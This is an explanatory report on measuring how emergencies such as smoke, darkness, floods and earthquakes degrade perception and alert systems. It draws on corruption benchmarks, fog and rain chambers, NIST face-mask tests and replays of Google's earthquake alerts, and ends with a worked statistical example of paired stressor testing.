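Snow barely affected the lidar-only detector on nuScenes-C but lowered the score of the best one on KITTI-C by 38%. The researchers suggest that bad weather in the nuScenes training data prepared the detectors, but they also simulated snow with different formulas on the two datasets, which may also explain the difference.

Newer detectors have made modest progress. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports an average loss of 6.7 points on nuScenes-C, compared with 7.4 for BEVFusion. *Robo3D* (2023) adds corruptions such as wet ground and missing lidar beams, which are relevant to floods and damaged sensors. But Dong and colleagues' 27 corruptions include no smoke, soot on a lens, flashing lights or overturned cars. Dong and colleagues also mostly apply them one at a time, whereas a house fire at night can combine several.

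### Does robustness to artificial weather carry over?

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) gave an early and discouraging answer. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 classifiers in 213 conditions, which included artificial corruptions and new collections of unaltered photographs. A model can score higher on new photographs simply because it is more accurate in general. If one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's falls from 90% to 76%, the second still scores higher but has lost much more. Taori and colleagues therefore calculated how well a model with a given ordinary accuracy usually does on the new photographs, and counted only accuracy above that level as robustness.

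By that measure, robustness to artificial corruption was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural change. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several kinds of natural change, and it didn't always work.

Those natural changes did not include bad weather on roads. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. It compared each model's score on artificially altered pictures with its score on ACDC's real images of fog, snow, rain and night.

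| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruption is a reliable stand-in when researchers compare models by their average scores, but this is too generous for particular emergencies. Scores in artificial fog accounted for only about 12% of the variation in scores in real fog, and scores on pictures overlaid with frost predicted real-fog scores better. The result for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. The researchers also compared raw scores, so part of the 0.76 may reflect better models scoring higher in general, an effect that Taori and colleagues had removed.

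Even a perfect correlation between results in artificial and real fog would not establish the miss rate in real fog. If every model missed three times as many people in real fog as in artificial fog, the artificial test would still rank the models correctly, but a buyer who relied on its miss rates would expect only a third of the actual misses.

More realistic fog might help. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) describes Clear2Fog, which addresses two weaknesses of the earlier benchmarks by estimating the distance to each part of a scene and using one physical framework for both camera and lidar. But a realistic appearance isn't enough. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, matches its artificial rain and snow to real pictures on two measures of appearance each, but states that this match doesn't establish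 whether the same models would do best in real weather.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that the web pictures used to train large models already include blurred, foggy and badly compressed ones. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show that a model has trained on similar pictures, not that it can handle unfamiliar ones. This matters if the score is supposed to predict performance in conditions nobody anticipated, but not if the model only has to work in fog.

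Li and colleagues devised six distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiles of other photographs. They compared 58 vision models with 19 people, and the best models matched or beat the best people. This is good evidence that machines don't always fail on unfamiliar images. However, a photo mosaic is very different from an image of a person under rubble.

### Generated fires and floods

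In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a model that generates driving scenes, with matching camera and lidar data, from written prompts and other instructions. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large collection of videos. The published examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a drive out of a fire. These scenes, unlike altered photographs, can change in response to the car's actions, so engineers can test its driving as well as its perception.

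It is hard to know whether the generated sensor data are accurate. Genie 3 may have learned what fires look like from videos, but ordinary videos contain no lidar data. Waymo describes how it trained the model to produce lidar data too, but gives no figures on how closely the results match real scans. If a generator left out the false echoes that smoke causes, a car might pass a test in a simulated fire and fail in a real one. Waymo probably has few real scans of fires to check against, since one reason to generate such data is that real recordings are scarce.

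Two months after the announcement, a Waymo drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, which shows that being able to simulate floods doesn't ensure that the cars are ready for real ones. The incident doesn't prove that the simulation was wrong, because Waymo hasn't said whether it had simulated such a road, and the recall also indicated a planning error.

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, propose five levels of evidence for simulators of this kind:

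| Level | What developers must show |
|---|---|
| 0 | The generated world looks plausible |
| 1 | Different actions by the car lead to different outcomes |
| 2 | The simulator matches reality within stated limits and refuses to run outside them |
| 3 | Engineers can tell the simulator's errors from the driving software's |
| 4 | Results in the simulator predict results on the road |

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two research models, Vista and Epona, and the one that produced better-looking video followed the car's actions less well. Level 2 is the hardest for emergencies. If the training data contain almost no fires, a simulator that generated only scenes within its limits would have to reject most of the fire scenes engineers want. Oefinger and colleagues also say that there is no general method yet for reliably recognising when a simulator is outside its limits.

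A detector can even give the right answer in a generated scene for the wrong reason. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared real street images with generated copies of the same scenes. For each image, they used an optimiser to look for a small change that would shift a model's output by a set amount. The parts that had to change indicate what the output depended on. A steering model might choose the same angle for both images but rely on lane markings in the real one and a flaw in the sky in the copy.

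Across ten image generators and three perception models, neither realistic appearance nor matching outputs reliably indicated that a model was using the same evidence in a generated image as in the real one. The method only approximates what a model relies on, and Safaei and colleagues limit their claims to one set of ordinary driving scenes. Still, if it is this hard to confirm that the evidence matches on ordinary streets, where a real image is available for comparison, it will be harder for a fire.

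Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, thought perception was especially difficult to test in simulation. A simulator that is good enough to test planning may not reproduce reflections and sensor effects well enough to test a detector. But simulation allows clean comparisons. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each unfamiliar route with a familiar one at the same place and in the same traffic, so any difference in driving must come from the unfamiliar element. *Fail2Drive* doesn't claim that its results transfer directly to real roads.

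### Real fog, rain and darkness

A fog chamber puts real droplets between a real sensor and its target. The French research institute Cerema runs one in Clermont-Ferrand that is 30 metres long, 5.5 metres wide and 2 metres high, according to *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019). It produces fog with an average droplet diameter of either 2 or 6 micrometres, and thermal cameras should perform better in the finer fog. Instruments measure visibility from 5 to 1,000 metres once a second, according to *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020). Researchers can therefore record how far a sensor can detect objects at a known fog density, which they can seldom do on a road.

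The scenes in the fog chamber are much simpler than an emergency. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) describes a stationary arrangement of a car, a tyre, an exhaust pipe, a traffic sign and mannequins of a man, a woman and a child. The chamber's length also limits the tests, because a car at 65 mph needs about twice that distance just to brake.

The CARISSMA centre in Ingolstadt, Germany, has an indoor rain-test area of 50 by 4 metres. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) used it to test a camera, a lidar and a radar together in 16 to 98 millimetres of rain an hour. The rain that reaches the sensors can differ from the machine's setting. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from CARISSMA's outdoor system, where a setting of 50 millimetres an hour produced about 31. At Cerema, a setting of 175 produced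 about 139.

Rain from nozzles also falls unevenly and can have the wrong mix of drop sizes. In one experiment that Xia and colleagues describe, a lidar received fewer echoes from a target as the rain got heavier, then more at the heaviest setting, which the experimenters attributed to a change of nozzles. Xia and colleagues recommend measuring the rain along the whole path between sensor and target and comparing it with natural rain. Smoke tests would need similar checks.

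EN 54, the European standard for smoke detectors, already specifies how to produce smoke from test fires of smouldering wood, smouldering cotton, burning plastic foam and burning liquid fuel in a room of set dimensions. A laboratory could make tests of perception in smoke easier to repeat by placing a camera, a lidar and a mannequin in such a room, though the room would be too short for testing cars at speed.

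IIHS has included night-time braking for pedestrians in its car safety ratings since 2022, and its European counterpart, Euro NCAP, also tests at night. Both use mannequins on a clear track. These tests cover the whole system, from sensor to brakes, but leave out smoke, rubble and emergency vehicles, and the usual IIHS test also leaves out reflective clothing. NHTSA's 2024 standard for automatic braking includes tests in darkness but excludes testing in rain or when fog, smoke or ash affects visibility. These exclusions make results comparable between cars, but they also allow a car to pass without being tested in smoke.

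In 2021, AAA simulated rain by spraying water on the windscreens of cars as they approached a stationary target. The cars hit the target in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. The spray reproduced drops on the glass but not rain in the air between the car and the target, so cars could do worse in heavy natural rain.

### Eye charts for robots

The US standards institute NIST works with emergency crews to develop standard tests for rescue robots, which the standards organisation ASTM publishes. NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* covers movement, handling objects, sensors, batteries, radio links and operator skill. Testers first measure a robot's performance in easy conditions, then change the lighting, visibility or difficulty step by step. Competition courses, by contrast, usually combine many difficulties, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a failure.

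One of the sensor tests, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Sensing*, uses an eye chart to measure how much detail a robot's pictures give a remote operator or a vision program. The test includes lighting because a lamp bright enough for distant objects can wash out nearby ones. ASTM has also proposed a thermal version with targets that differ in temperature from their background.

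If a robot succeeds in all 30 repetitions in NIST's procedure, and the attempts are independent and representative, its true failure rate is very likely below 10%. That limit is useful for a robot but weak for a car, which may need to miss far fewer than one obstacle in ten.

Testers could put an eye chart beside each mannequin in a smoke test at almost no cost. The chart could help explain why a detector missed a mannequin, though it doesn't test whether the detector can recognise a casualty. If an operator can read fine marks through the smoke but the detector misses the mannequin beside them, the picture probably contained enough information and the detector was at fault. If nobody can read even the largest marks, more training data would be unlikely to help.

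### Hazards without a broken part

ISO 26262, a long-standing standard for carmakers, covers hazards that arise when electronics break or software malfunctions. It doesn't cover a detector that misses a fire engine even though both the camera and the software are working as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the term "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

NHTSA's administrator applied the term "functional insufficiency" to driverless cars at emergency scenes. In the standard, it covers weaknesses in both the specification and the performance of a system. The specification is insufficient if, for example, engineers never specified what a car should do at police tape. A car that is specified to stop for fire engines, but whose detector misses them when their lights flash, has insufficient performance. The flashing lights are then a "triggering condition",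 a circumstance that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. These terms suit emergencies because they cover the event that exposes a weakness as well as the weakness itself.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers are supposed to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. But the standard doesn't prescribe a test in smoke or a maximum miss rate. A developer who never considers that smoke could trigger a failure could follow every step and still not test for it. Xia and colleagues do report that an ISO group is developing methods for testing sensors in bad weather, based on a draft standard for car lidars.

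### Asking for distances

One item in NHTSA's July 2026 letter to Tesla, part of the investigation into Tesla's visibility alarm, may be the most practical model for public reporting. The agency asks how far away the system can detect something, how far away it can classify it, and how accurately it measures relative speed. Tesla must answer for clear, well-lit conditions and for fog, smoke and glare, and state how dense the fog or smoke was if it knows. If Tesla has no such figures, it must supply comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to differ from clear conditions.

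These distances are easier to interpret than an average precision score because anyone can compare them with a stopping distance. Suppose a car can detect an obstacle in smoke at 40 metres but can't classify it until 20 metres, takes half a second to react, and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It can stop in time from about 46 mph if it brakes on detection, but only from about 30 mph if it waits for a classification. A regulator could use such figures to set a speed limit for each density of smoke.

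The request would need some changes to serve as a routine report. It has no entry for darkness, although many crashes at emergency scenes happened at night, and none for dust, which is one of the conditions under investigation. A maximum distance can also overstate the performance of a system that detects an object once at 100 metres but usually misses it until 30 metres. Companies would have to state how often the system succeeds at each distance, and they would all need to use the same objects, because a fire engine is much easier to detect than a firefighter kneeling beside it.

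The letter also includes a request for Tesla to identify the visibility problems its system cannot recognise at all. Tesla can list only the problems it has thought of, but drivers would learn more from even an incomplete list than from a general warning about bad weather.

### The nuclear rule

Nuclear regulators require something closer to an emergency test. The US rule 10 CFR 50.49, adopted in 1983, covers electrical equipment that has to work during and after certain accidents, including some of the instruments operators use to follow what is happening. For example, if a burst pipe would fill a pump motor's room with hot steam, the plant's owner has to establish that the motor would still work in that steam.

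Owners first calculate the most severe conditions that a planned-for accident would create at the equipment's location. These include temperature, pressure, humidity, chemical sprays, radiation and flooding. The rule also requires owners to consider ageing, effects that are worse in combination, and a margin for uncertainty. They can test the same or similar equipment, or draw on experience with it under similar conditions, if analysis supports the comparison. Calculation isn't enough without at least some test data.

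Much of this would also work for sensors. Engineers could heat a camera, coat its lens with soot and spray it with water, then measure whether it still produces a usable picture. They could test old, scratched cameras as well as new ones, and combine smoke with darkness and flashing lights. A fleet may also have an advantage over a power plant, because thousands of cars run identical software and one careful test of a version applies to all of them if their sensors are the same.

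Learned perception is harder to qualify than equipment such as cables because a few numbers can't describe the accident. If a cable survives steam at 170 °C, engineers can usually expect it to survive the same steam at 150 °C. A detector that finds a standing mannequin in dense smoke may miss a person lying down in thin smoke. A change that helps in one setting can also hurt in another. A reflective jacket improved a Mazda's braking on a dark road but worsened it under street lighting. Testing in denser smoke than expected therefore protects against information loss but not against unfamiliar objects. Tests would have to vary the people, vehicles and damage in the scene as well as the air.

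Software updates are another problem, because a carmaker may replace its detector several times a year, while a cable stays much the same apart from ageing, which the rule covers. Repeating every fire test for each version would be expensive. A company could store the sensor recordings from one set of tests and run each new detector on them, then repeat the physical tests when it changes the sensors or when a new detector does worse on the recordings. The recordings can't show how a car would have moved after a different decision, but they are well suited to counting the people and vehicles a detector misses.

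Qualification also depends on choosing a severe enough accident to test against. On the first evening of the Fukushima disaster, a gauge in Unit 1 showed water above the top of the nuclear fuel when the level had probably fallen below it. Heat had evaporated water from the gauge's reference pipe, so the gauge kept giving a plausible but wrong reading.

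## How could the effect of an emergency on perception be measured?

Existing fog chambers, standards and benchmarks mostly show how well a system performs in one difficult condition. To measure the effect of an emergency, testers need to compare a system's miss rate in emergency scenes with its miss rate in ordinary scenes that have similar objects at similar distances, using the same detection threshold for both.

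Testers can compare the miss rates in emergencies and in ordinary conditions by subtracting or dividing them. The difference is the number of extra misses per hundred objects, which a rescue service needs to estimate harm. The ratio shows how badly a test in ordinary conditions would mislead a buyer. A rise in the miss rate from 40% to 60% is a difference of 20 percentage points but a ratio of only 1.5, while a rise from 0.1% to 2% is a difference of 1.9 points and a ratio of 20. The ratio can make a bad system look good, because a detector that misses 40% of people in all conditions has a perfect ratio of 1. A laboratory should therefore publish both miss rates, the difference and the ratio beside the usual average. It should also publish the false alarms, since any detector can miss fewer objects if it is set to report more detections.

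### Face masks as a paired test

The closest match for an emergency scene is the same scene without the stressor (any condition that might cause errors, such as smoke). Testers can record the scene both ways and compare the results, as Feldman and colleagues did by filming a car with its emergency lights off and then on.

The COVID-19 pandemic led to a much larger paired test. Masks were a crisis-correlated shift, because people wore them in response to the pandemic and developers had built most face-recognition software for bare faces. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 algorithms that developers had sent to NIST before the pandemic. Each had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, one from an application for immigration benefits and the other from a US border crossing. The researchers used the original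 border photographs and then copies with digitally drawn masks, and compared miss rates at thresholds that let through no more than one impostor in 100,000.

Because the photographs were otherwise identical, any change in the results must have come from the drawn mask. The most accurate algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of people without masks and about 5% with the largest mask, which hid about 70% of the face. The mask therefore raised the failure rate by 4.7 percentage points, to about 17 times its original level. Accuracy on bare faces also did not reliably predict accuracy on masked ones. Some algorithms that missed fewer than 1% of bare faces missed between 20% and 50% of masked faces.

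*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) repeated the test that November with 65 algorithms submitted after mid-March, when developers knew to expect masks.

| | Submitted before the pandemic | Submitted since mid-March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Best miss rates, bare faces | 0.3% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Best miss rates, masked faces | About 5% | 2.4–5% |
| Miss rates of some algorithms that were good on bare faces | 20–50% | 10–40% |
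| Rise for the median algorithm, nose uncovered | 10 times | 6 times |
| Rise for the median algorithm, typical mask | 25 times | 20 times |
| Rise for the median algorithm, mask up to the eyes | 36 times | 30 times |

Within months, the median miss rate on masked faces fell by about a quarter, and a few developers cut theirs by as much as a factor of ten. Every new algorithm still did worse with masks than without. Ngan and colleagues likened the best results on masked faces to the state of the art on bare faces in mid-2017, so the masks people wore in the pandemic set accuracy back by about three years.

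The July results better indicate how software will cope with the next unexpected crisis, because developers had not prepared for masks. The November results are more useful for choosing software during a pandemic. If a laboratory announces every stressor in advance, it can only get results like November's, from software whose developers had a chance to prepare.

Drawn masks are also easier to study than real ones. The program fitted each mask to the face and gave it a single colour. A real black mask can make a camera brighten the whole picture and wash out the area around the eyes, which is often the only part of the face the software can still use. Masks may therefore have a larger effect than the one measured.

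### Replaying an earthquake

Nobody can stage a large earthquake, but a company can run new software on sensor recordings it kept from a past one. Google did this after its earthquake warnings failed in Türkiye on 6 February 2023. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes the system. Motion sensors in phones pick up an earthquake's first, weaker waves, and software on Google's servers estimates its location and magnitude. Google then alerts people whom the slower, more damaging waves have not yet reached. It sends "Be Aware" alerts for light shaking and, for stronger shaking, "Take Action" alerts, which sound a loud alarm even on phones set to Do Not Disturb.

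The first earthquake, of magnitude 7.8, struck at 4:17 a.m., when many people were asleep. According to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*, Google's software estimated the magnitude at 4.5 after seven seconds and never above 4.9. Each step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so even the highest estimate understated the energy by a factor of more than 20,000. BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google sent 469 Take Action alerts when it could have sent 10 million. About half a million people got the quieter alert. During the second earthquake, of magnitude 7.5, the estimate reached only 6.3 and Google sent 8,158 Take Action alerts. The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people.

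Google's engineers found several causes. The software had based its estimates on only 10 seconds of data and had included phones with noisy readings. The alerts also made phones vibrate, which disturbed the sensors. The engineers extended the period to 30 seconds, excluded the noisier phones and stopped the vibration. When they ran the new software on data from the first earthquake, the magnitude estimate started at 4.6 and reached 7.4 after 24 seconds. The new software would have sent 10 million Take Action alerts, with up to 35 seconds of warning, and 67 million Be Aware alerts.

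*Las alertas de Google ofrecen advertencias de terremotos rápidas y baratas*, UNDEF's repost of a *Science* news story, reports that the engineers tested the changes on the data that had prompted them. The result is therefore strong evidence that they fixed the fault they had found, but weaker evidence about how the system will perform in the next large earthquake.

Recordings also depend on which alerts the old software sent. Most phones near the epicentre stayed quiet in 2023, so their owners had no alarm to respond to. If millions of phones had sounded an alarm, many people would have picked theirs up, and a phone has to lie still to sense an earthquake. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, suggest that people handling their phones after a mass alert may be one reason the system underestimated an aftershock in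 2025. A replay cannot include this effect unless engineers add it by hand.

A fairer test came in April 2025, when an earthquake of magnitude 6.2 struck under the Sea of Marmara while the updated software was in use. Mousavi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, calculated that 90% of the people in the shaken region lived where a correct alert could have reached them in time. Only about 1% of the alerted population felt no shaking. But about 8 million people experienced at least moderate shaking, the level meant to trigger a Take Action alert, and 99% of them lived outside the area that received one. For the remaining 1%, the alert came 7 to 18 seconds too late. The last alert was based on a magnitude estimate of 6.04, which was less than 0.2 too low, but that error was enough to confine the timely Take Action alerts largely to the sea. Most of the 8 million had already received some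 warning from a Be Aware alert, which is not designed to wake people.

First estimates of earthquake magnitude improved much more on average than in the worst case. Stogaitis (2025), in *Android Earthquake Alerts*, reports that their median error fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. In the rerun of the magnitude 7.8 earthquake, the error of the first estimate fell only from 3.3 to 3.2. The gain came from letting the software keep revising its estimate, but by 24 seconds the damaging waves had travelled about 70 to 85 kilometres.

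Two earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026, of magnitudes 7.2 and 7.5, tested the new software on large events. *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela* (Simon, 2026) reports 11.4 million alerts, including 1.4 million Take Action alerts. That is a great improvement on the earlier 469, but no one has published a count of the people who should have received one, so the miss rate is unknown.

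### Unfamiliar data or missing information?

A higher miss rate in emergencies could come from distribution shift or information loss. To separate the two, a laboratory can give the same emergency scenes to the deployed model, a retrained copy and an expert, and also record the scenes with a different sensor. The retraining data should come from other emergencies, as in leave-one-disaster-out evaluation of damage models. A second copy, retrained on an equal amount of ordinary data, serves as a control.

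| What happens to an object the deployed model missed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The copy retrained on emergencies finds it, but the copy retrained on ordinary data doesn't | Distribution shift |
| Both copies miss it, but an expert finds it in the same images | The information is there, but the models don't use it |
| Both copies and the expert miss it, but another sensor beside the camera detects it | Information loss in the camera |
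| Nothing detects it | It is hidden from every sensor tested, or all of them need improvement |

If an expert finds an object in the images, they must contain enough information to detect it. But an expert's failure to find an object doesn't show that the information is missing, because software may be able to use traces that no person would notice.

The 2023 earthquakes are a nearly complete example. The new software reached a magnitude estimate of 7.4 with the same phone recordings, so they evidently contained information that the old software had not used. Dedicated seismometers provide the comparison with another sensor. In *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025) replayed data from Turkish seismic stations through EPIC, an algorithm used in the US warning system. EPIC's first estimate was 5.6, less than five seconds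 after the earthquake began, and its highest was 6.7, at about 13 seconds. The early shaking was therefore enough to identify a dangerous earthquake, even if not yet its full magnitude.

Part of EPIC's remaining error arose because it uses at most four seconds of data from each station, so it missed the rupture's spread onto the main fault. Another system with a longer window estimated a magnitude of 7.5, but only after 40 seconds. Marcou and colleagues did not adjust EPIC for the replay, so their test is less open than Google's to the objection that the software was fitted to a known event. They also added realistic delivery delays, based on alerts sent to phones during 33 real earthquakes on the US West Coast. Without these delays, the replay would have overstated how much warning people had. Even with them, some areas with strong shaking would have had up to 20 seconds of warning, provided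 that the system alerted everyone expected to feel weak or light shaking.

For face masks, the causes of the lost accuracy are harder to separate. Some of the loss was avoidable, since new algorithms did better. But because NIST didn't test how well people could match the same photographs, it's unclear whether the remaining errors come from the hidden nose and mouth or from software that still makes poor use of the eyes.

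### Sixteen combinations

A building fire may bring darkness, smoke, flashing lights and debris that covers part of a person. Each of these four stressors can be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations. A laboratory that tests the ordinary scene and then each stressor alone covers five combinations and misses the 11 in which two or more stressors occur together.

Those cells matter when stressors interact, meaning their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a detector misses 1% of people in ordinary conditions, 3% in darkness and 4% in smoke. Darkness adds 2 percentage points and smoke adds 3, so without an interaction the detector would miss 6% in dark smoke. If it misses 30%, the interaction accounts for the other 24 points, which testing each stressor alone would not reveal.

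The second mask test found a large interaction of this kind in false matches, where the software accepts an impostor. Masking only the border photograph usually lowered the false-match rate by less than a factor of two. Masking both photographs raised it by a factor of 10 to 100 for most algorithms, perhaps because the masks made two strangers look alike. A system set to accept one impostor in 100,000 could then accept as many as one in 1,000. Two algorithms, from the companies Idemia and Pensees, kept a nearly constant rate in every combination tested, so the increase was avoidable.

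Testing all 16 cells doesn't require 16 times as many recordings as testing one, because every recording helps to measure the effect of each stressor. For example, half the cells contain smoke and half don't, so all the recordings can be used to estimate the effect of smoke. A laboratory short of money could test a balanced set of eight cells. It could still estimate each stressor's own effect if interactions among three or more stressors are negligible, but it couldn't tell some pairs of interactions apart. If a fire crew is most likely to meet all four stressors at once, the eight cells should include that combination.

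### Three hundred clean emergencies

A system that misses nothing in a small test may still have a high miss rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is approximately 3/*n*. That value is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate, because at any higher rate, a test with no misses would occur less than 5% of the time.

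| Independent trials with no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 60 | About 5% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

A developer therefore needs about 300 emergencies without a miss to claim a miss rate under 1%. With one miss, it would need about 475.

The trials also have to be independent, and frames from the same event are not. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent frames by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of frames per event and *ρ* is the correlation between frames from the same event. If a camera records 100 frames at each of 20 fires and *ρ* = 0.5, the 2,000 frames are equivalent to about 40 independent ones. If none of the frames contained a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 7.5%, whereas treating every frame as independent would give 0.15%.

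The same problem affects the earthquake alerts. More than 16 million phones received an alert during the Marmara earthquake, but one magnitude estimate determined who got which alert, so together they count as a single trial of how the system handles earthquakes.

### A small test from start to finish

Suppose a company sells ceiling cameras that show firefighters which rooms still have people in them. (The company and all its results are invented.) On most days the lights are on and the air is clear, but a fire can fill a room with smoke and cut the power. When the power and lights are out, each camera runs on a battery and uses its own infrared lamp.

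Before the test, a laboratory and the fire service agree that a miss is a five-second clip in which the system doesn't report a person above the product's normal threshold. Each clip counts once, however many frames it contains. To pass, the system must have a miss rate whose 95% upper confidence bound is below 10% in smoke and darkness together.

**Recording.** The laboratory puts a heated mannequin in each of 60 rooms of a disused office block, varying its clothes, posture and position. It records every room in four conditions: lit and clear, dark and clear, lit and smoky, and dark and smoky. It also records each room without the mannequin to count false alarms. The laboratory makes the smoke with small test fires and uses an instrument to check that the extinction coefficient stays near 0.5 per metre. At that level, a mannequin 4 metres away in a lit room keeps about 14% of its contrast.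 Once the smoke has gone, the laboratory repeats some of the clear recordings in case soot on the lens has changed the picture.

**Results.** The table shows how many mannequins the system missed.

| | Clear air | Smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Lights on | 3 of 60 (5%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
| Lights off | 6 of 60 (10%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |

The system's miss rate is 5% in ordinary conditions and 55% in dark smoke, which is 50 points higher, or 11 times as high. If dark smoke is present 0.1% of the time and conditions are otherwise ordinary, the average miss rate is still only 5.05%.

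Darkness alone raises the miss rate by 5 percentage points and smoke alone raises it by 10, so without an interaction the system would have missed 12 mannequins (20%) in dark smoke. The lamp probably explains most of the other 21 misses, because smoke weakens its light on the way out and again on the way back, and reflects some of it before it reaches the mannequin, as it does with lidar.

Because the test is paired, the laboratory can count the rooms where the result changed. In 31 rooms, the system found the mannequin in ordinary conditions but missed it in dark smoke, and in one room it did the reverse. The 95% interval for the difference in miss rates runs from about 37 to 63 percentage points. The ratio of the miss rates is much less certain, from about 4 to 34, because the system missed the mannequin only three times in ordinary conditions.

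To find out why the detector misses mannequins in smoke, the company retrains one copy of it on smoky recordings from a different building and another on the same number of ordinary recordings. The laboratory sets each copy's threshold so that the copy raises as many false alarms in the empty rooms as the original does. Of the 33 mannequins the original missed in dark smoke, the copy retrained on ordinary recordings finds one and the copy retrained on smoky recordings finds 15. Unfamiliarity with smoke therefore explains about 14 of the misses.

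Firefighters then watch the same clips, mixed with clips of empty rooms, and find six of the remaining 18 mannequins. Better software might find those six too. A thermal camera mounted beside the original detects 10 of the other 12, which suggests that the smoke kept the information out of the ordinary camera's picture. More training would be a poor way to find those 10, so the company adds a thermal camera to its product.

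Retesting the new version requires 60 rooms that the engineers have not used to improve it. The system can miss one mannequin and still pass, but two misses would put the upper bound on its miss rate just over 10%. Even with no misses, the upper bound would be about 5%, and the result would apply only to rooms and smoke like those in the test. The fire service would also want to compare the system with its current practice of searching every room.

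### Can an emergency be staged or sampled?

Developers can tune their software to a staged emergency, as Kidd and Spivey feared carmakers would do with the standard test mannequin. Both mask tests used digitally drawn masks, so the results can't show whether errors fell because the software got better at recognizing masked faces in general, or partly because it got better at recognizing faces with plain digital shapes on them.

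Laboratories can make it harder for developers to prepare for a particular test by keeping some rooms, objects and stressors secret and replacing them after each round. They should report the first result on a new stressor separately, since developers will start to prepare for it afterwards. Releasing the old recordings after each round would let engineers examine faults and work on fixing them, while keeping the next test unfamiliar.

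The more serious objection is that real emergencies vary too much for any test to represent them. The 3/*n* bound applies only to the kind of event that testers sampled, so results from 300 office fires are weak evidence about a flood. In Venezuela, for example, the earthquakes struck about 39 seconds apart, and Google's software treated their overlapping waves as one large event, The Next Web reports. It is not known whether anyone went without a warning as a result. The main shocks in Türkiye were nine hours apart, so replaying them could not have exposed this error. But one of the Marmara aftershocks was a magnitude 5.0 earthquake that the system failed to separate from a smaller one 22 seconds earlier. An engineer who looked through all the recordings, including those of minor events, could have found the weakness before the earthquakes in Venezuela.

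The variety of emergencies is a reason to draw limited conclusions from any one test, and to combine staged tests with real recordings. A staged test can show that smoke or darkness causes a system to miss things, because the laboratory controls everything else. Measuring how often a system fails across all real emergencies requires a sample of them. Such a sample is feasible for driverless cars, because a large fleet routinely meets emergency crews. A regulator could choose 300 of those encounters at random and have people mark every person, vehicle and barrier in the recordings. It would have to find the encounters by comparing dispatch records with the cars' locations, because the cars' own detections would leave out any encounter they missed.
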